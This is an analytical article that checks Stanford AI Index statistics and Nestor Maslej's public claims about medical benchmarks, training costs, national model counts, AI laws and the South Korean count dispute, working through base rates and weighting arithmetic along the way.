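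Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper, and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (736, according to the paper). This is good evidence that some of the predictions were right, but 736 is about 0.2% of the most stable group. Making a material also doesn't show that it has a use, so the critics' point about usefulness still holds, although GNoME may help chemists decide what to try first.

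### Exam scores and patients

MedQA is a benchmark of more than 60,000 questions from medical board exams. The best score rose from 67.6% in 2022 to 90.2% in 2023, which led the AI Index to announce that "highly knowledgeable medical AI has arrived". OpenAI's o1 model held the record in the 2025 edition, with 96.0%.

Microsoft researchers set the 2023 record with GPT-4 Medprompt, a method for prompting GPT-4. With simpler prompts, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, so almost nine points of the 22.6-point rise came from prompting an existing model differently. Doctors who use such a model with ordinary prompts may not get the performance the record suggests.

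An exam question also comes with the relevant facts already selected, whereas a doctor has to find them. The 2024 chapter covers a harder test, MedAlign, for which clinicians wrote 983 questions and instructions about patients' electronic health records. The best system, a version of GPT-4, got 65.0% right. The AI Index acknowledged that exam benchmarks miss much of what clinicians do. Even MedAlign doesn't measure whether patients recover sooner or live longer. To measure that, researchers would need trials that compare care with and without the AI.

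High accuracy can also be less useful than it sounds. The chapter reports that PANDA, a Chinese system for finding pancreatic lesions on scans, correctly identified 92.9% of the people with a lesion and 99.9% of those without one. Suppose that doctors used it to screen 100,000 people, of whom 20 had a lesion:

- Correct alarms: 20 × 0.929 ≈ 19
- False alarms: 99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100

About five of every six alarms would be false. Screening might still be worthwhile because doctors often find pancreatic cancer too late to operate, but that depends on how much harm follow-up tests cause and whether earlier treatment saves lives.

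### Counts of medical devices

The chapter's third kind of evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised. The AI Index counted 139 for 2022, up 12.1% from 2021 and more than 45 times the number in 2012, though this multiple means little because the 2012 number was only three. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported 223 devices for 2023, up from six in 2015. The 2024 edition had shown five for 2015, so counts for past years seem to change in the device list, as in the incident database.

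Of the 139 devices from 2022, 121 were for radiology. The count therefore reflects the spread of AI in radiology much better than its spread through medicine. It also doesn't show how many hospitals bought the devices or how often doctors use them.

The 2024 edition calls the AI devices "approved" and notes that the FDA reviews their safety and effectiveness. Most of them, however, reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device can meet that standard without any trial showing that patients do better. As of October 2023, none of the authorised devices used generative AI or a large language model, so they relied on different technology from the models with record scores on MedQA.

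## What Maslej told policymakers and the press, and how the figures held up

Maslej presented the Index's findings to two parliaments, on podcasts and in articles for Stanford HAI. His main points changed little from year to year: companies had overtaken universities, the best models cost far more to train than before, the United States led China, and governments were starting to respond. Some of these points had better evidence than others.

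### Two parliamentary hearings

On 9 June 2022, Maslej appeared before a Canadian parliamentary committee studying facial recognition. *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2022), the House of Commons transcript, shows that he spoke as a private citizen but used the Index's data. He said that in 2017 some of the top algorithms had error rates of 20% to 50% on certain US government tests. By 2021, none had an error rate above 3%, and the best had one of 0.1%. He added that 18 of 24 US government agencies used the technology, six of them to find leads in criminal investigations.

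The tests measured one-to-one verification, which checks whether two photos show the same person. Maslej pointed out that the best algorithms got 999 of 1,000 visa photos right, but only 970 of 1,000 photos in which faces were in shadow or turned away. He wanted agencies to be open about such differences between testing and use.

Police often search for one face among many, which gives more chances for a false match. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, told the committee that a Welsh police force had reported about 92% false positives. Her figure does not contradict Maslej's, because even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. If ten of 100,000 people scanned are on the watchlist, and the system flags all ten plus one in 1,000 of the others, about 91% of its alarms would be false.

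Two committee members asked Maslej whether he supported a moratorium on facial recognition, and he declined to answer both times. But he said there was enough data to act on some issues, and that "an absence of absolute data does not mean that we shouldn't take action". That was his own judgement, and he told the committee that the Index made no concrete recommendations.

Maslej was also asked whether AI companies funded Stanford or HAI. He replied that he was not familiar with the institute's finances. As a research associate, he may well not have known about them, but his answer left out that companies that build AI had helped pay for the Index since 2017.

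A year later, on 15 June 2023, he addressed an Italian committee that was examining how parliament could use AI. The Chamber of Deputies' *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work* (2024) only summarizes his evidence, so some of the emphasis may be the committee's. He covered most of the 2023 edition, from investment to public opinion, and warned that a few companies might come to control AI development. He also predicted that AI's ability to improve itself would speed up science, a claim that went well beyond what the Index had measured.

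### Briefings, talks and citations

The OECD's profile page *Nestor Maslej* lists him as a member of its expert group on an OECD AI index. It also says he briefed "high-level US policymakers", but doesn't name them or give dates. The two parliamentary hearings are therefore much better documented. Maslej gave the Stanford seminar on the 2025 edition (Stanford HAI, *Presenting the 2025 AI Index Report*, 2025), and Ray Perrault presented the 2023 edition there (Stanford HAI, *Ray Perrault*, 2023). Maslej also discussed the 2022 and 2023 editions on a podcast about globalisation (Last Week on Earth with GARI, *The Progress of AI*, 2023).

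Policymakers also heard about the Index from other people's testimony. In September 2025, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (Turner Lee, 2025) cites the 2025 edition twice, once to support a statement that governments were spending billions on language data and their own AI infrastructure, and once to support a statement that some governments and businesses were coming to rely on more autonomous models for important decisions. Maslej's name is in the footnotes because he was the report's first-listed author. Neither footnote gives a page number, which makes it hard to find her evidence in a report of more than 450 pages.

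### Industry's lead over universities

Maslej told the Italian deputies that industry had produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022 and academia only three. He attributed the gap to the rising cost of models and the computing power they need. His worry about concentration also appeared in the 2023 edition, where Jack Clark and Perrault wrote in their opening letter that "a small set of private sector actors" increasingly defined AI. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic later made a similar point to the Chamber of Deputies and called on governments to invest in their own ability to monitor and evaluate AI.

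The AI Index listed 51 notable models from industry and 15 from academia for 2023, as Maslej wrote in Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024). He concluded that industry "continues to lead", which was correct, although the ratio had fallen from almost 11 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. Universities probably did not recover that much in a year, so the change may owe more to which models made the list, and the exact ratio for any one year is uncertain. Industry's dominance is still well established, and by 2025 it accounted for over 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

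A large share of the models also does not prove that a few companies control AI, which depends on how many companies there are and how closely they compete. In 2025, Maslej described a competitive market in which four or five developers had models with similar scores, according to Gradient Flow's *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report* (2025), a heavily edited interview.

### What it costs to train a model

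The 2023 edition put the cost of training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at about $50,000, and that of Google's PaLM, from 2022, at about $8 million. The 2024 edition gave $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These are estimates, which analysts work out in three steps:

1. Find out how many chips the developer used and for how long. If the developer has not said, estimate this from the amount of calculation the training required and the speed of the chips.
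2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours to get chip-hours.
3. Multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting one chip for an hour.

For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days use 21.6 million chip-hours. Training then costs $43.2 million at $2 per chip-hour and $64.8 million at $3, so the assumed price matters as much as the amount of computing.

The method leaves out researchers' salaries, the cost of data, and the experiments and failed attempts that come before the final training run. It also uses rental prices, although Google trains its models on its own chips. The estimates are therefore closest to what an outsider would pay to rent the hardware for the final run. The 2024 edition also quoted Sam Altman as saying that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which could be consistent with the $78 million estimate if he included some of these other expenses.

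Stanford HAI worked with Epoch on the estimates for the 2024 edition and raised its earlier estimate of PaLM's training cost from about $8 million to $12.4 million. An error of that size matters when comparing two similar models, but it hardly affects the trend, because Gemini Ultra's estimated cost is more than 3,800 times GPT-2's.

Maslej put these figures under the heading "AI Gets More Expensive", which is true of training the largest models, but using a model of a given quality became much cheaper. He told Gradient Flow that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on the MMLU benchmark had fallen from $20 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. He was right that the price fell more than 280-fold, but this took almost two years, not the "year and a half" in the interview.

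### The United States and China

Another heading in Maslej's 2024 article was "Worldwide, America Dominates." This fits the figures for models and investment. US institutions produced 61 notable models in 2023, compared with 21 from the European Union and 15 from China, and US private investment in AI was nearly nine times China's. But in the same article, Stanford HAI reported that 61% of the world's AI patents came from China, which had also installed more robots than all other countries combined.

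A year later the US still led on notable models, by 40 to 15. Maslej now stressed quality, telling Gradient Flow that the best Chinese models had almost caught up with the best American ones. A country can make fewer models and still have one of the best, so the number of models was a poor guide to quality. He also said that US research was of higher quality "on average", because the US produced far more of the 100 most-cited AI papers. That shows a US lead among the most-cited papers, but it doesn't show that the average US paper was better.

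The European numbers are harder to believe. The EU had 21 notable models in the 2024 edition, and the whole of Europe had three in the 2025 edition. Such a steep one-year fall probably reflects changes in how Epoch selected models or assigned them to countries at least as much as any decline in European research.

### Laws, regulations and mentions

Maslej told the Italian committee that countries were passing more AI laws. The 2023 edition supports this, as it counted one law in 2016 and 37 in 2022 across the same 127 countries. The rise from 18 laws in the 2022 edition to 37 in the 2023 edition is poor evidence, because the 2022 edition covered only 25 countries. The average per country fell from 0.72 to 0.29 between the two editions, but that doesn't show that lawmaking slowed, because the countries added in 2023 may have been less active in AI to begin with.

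In 2024, he cited broader signs of political interest. Legislators around the world had mentioned AI 2,175 times in 2023, nearly double the number from the year before, and US regulators had passed a record 25 AI-related regulations. The count of mentions measures attention to AI, not support for regulating it, because it includes mentions by politicians who oppose regulation.

Maslej told Gradient Flow that by 2025 governments' discussion of AI had moved from safety towards economic opportunity, and noted that Canada, France, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had each committed more than $1 billion to AI. The commitments are fact, but it is his interpretation that these governments had become less concerned with safety, since a government can pay for data centres and regulate AI at the same time.

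### The South Korean dispute

Asia Business Daily (2024) reported that the 2024 edition listed no South Korean foundation models for 2023, although the country had more AI patents per person than any other. The edition listed 109 from the US, 20 from China, eight from the United Kingdom and four from the United Arab Emirates.

South Korea's science ministry objected through its consulate in San Francisco. According to *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준* (장, 2026), an article in ZDNet Korea, the ministry named five models that Stanford HAI had missed: Naver's HyperCLOVA X, LG's Exaone, Samsung's Gauss, Konan Technology's Konan LLM and NCSoft's VARCO. The objection was sound, since Naver, for instance, had introduced HyperCLOVA X in August 2023, within the year the count covered.

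Stanford HAI took its data on foundation models from Ecosystem Graphs, a list that Stanford researchers maintain with help from the public. It warned in a footnote to the 2024 edition that the list might undercount models from some countries, such as South Korea and China. The caveat was accurate, but news reports repeated the count of zero without it.

Notable models are on a different list, which Epoch compiles. A foundation model need not be important enough for Epoch's list, and a notable model may be too specialised to count as a foundation model. South Korea had no models on that list in 2024 either, but its later gains were all on Epoch's list:

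| Edition | List | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Foundation models | 0 | 109 | 20 |
| 2024 | Notable models | 0 | 61 | 15 |
| 2025 | Notable models | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 2026 | Notable models | 5, corrected to 8 | 50 | 30 |

LG's Exaone 3.5 was the only Korean model in the 2025 edition, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025). The same newspaper's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) called this a partial redemption after the "humiliating" count of zero the year before.

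In April 2026, after Maslej had stepped down, Stanford HAI counted five South Korean models. The ministry and ZDNet Korea asked it to check again. On 23 April, the ministry announced that the count would rise to eight, including all five models from a government programme to develop South Korean foundation models (Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026)). LG had made four of the eight, and Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud one each, according to Digital Today (2026). By June, 장 had reported that Stanford HAI had made the correction, but EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) still contained the old figure in November.

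장 wrote that the correction had damaged the Index's credibility. South Korea ranked third both before the correction, with five models, and after it, with eight. But the original count missed three of the eight models, which shows how unreliable small national counts can be. South Korean developers also vary in how much they publish about their models, which makes the models easier for foreign researchers to miss.

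The government has since opened an AI policy centre whose work will include collecting data on South Korean models and sending it to organisations abroad that compare countries. In August 2026, the ministry announced that Epoch had listed the latest models from all four teams still in the ministry's programme, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). South Korea's count should now be more complete, but countries whose governments do not check the list may still be undercounted. Part of any future gap between countries could therefore reflect which governments complained.

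### How the Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries

Maslej's successor, Sha Sajadieh, said in a ZDNet Korea interview, *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (김, 2026), that the Index does not give countries an overall rank, and that a country's position depends on the indicator. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the companion website that Maslej managed, does combine indicators into a ranking. It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, according to Stanford HAI's page *Nestor Maslej*. The tool puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

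score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the scores, and users can change the weights.

A simplified example with two indicators from Asia Business Daily shows how much the weights matter. South Korea had 10.26 AI patents per 100,000 people and the US had 4.23. Private AI investment was $1.39 billion in South Korea and $67.2 billion in the US. If both indicators are scaled from 0 to 100, with zero as the lowest value, South Korea scores 100 for patents and 2 for investment, while the US scores 41 and 100. With equal weights, the US leads by 71 to 51. If patents count for 80% of the total, South Korea leads by 80 to 53. The ranking therefore depends on how much someone values patents relative to investment.

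### How quickly the findings on mathematics dated

In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI reported that AI still trailed people on competition-level mathematics. A year later, Maslej told Gradient Flow that scores on benchmarks considered hard in 2023 had risen by 20 to 60 percentage points in a year. He added that even good systems still struggled with FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from Epoch.

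On 20 November 2026, 31 months after the 2024 edition came out, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
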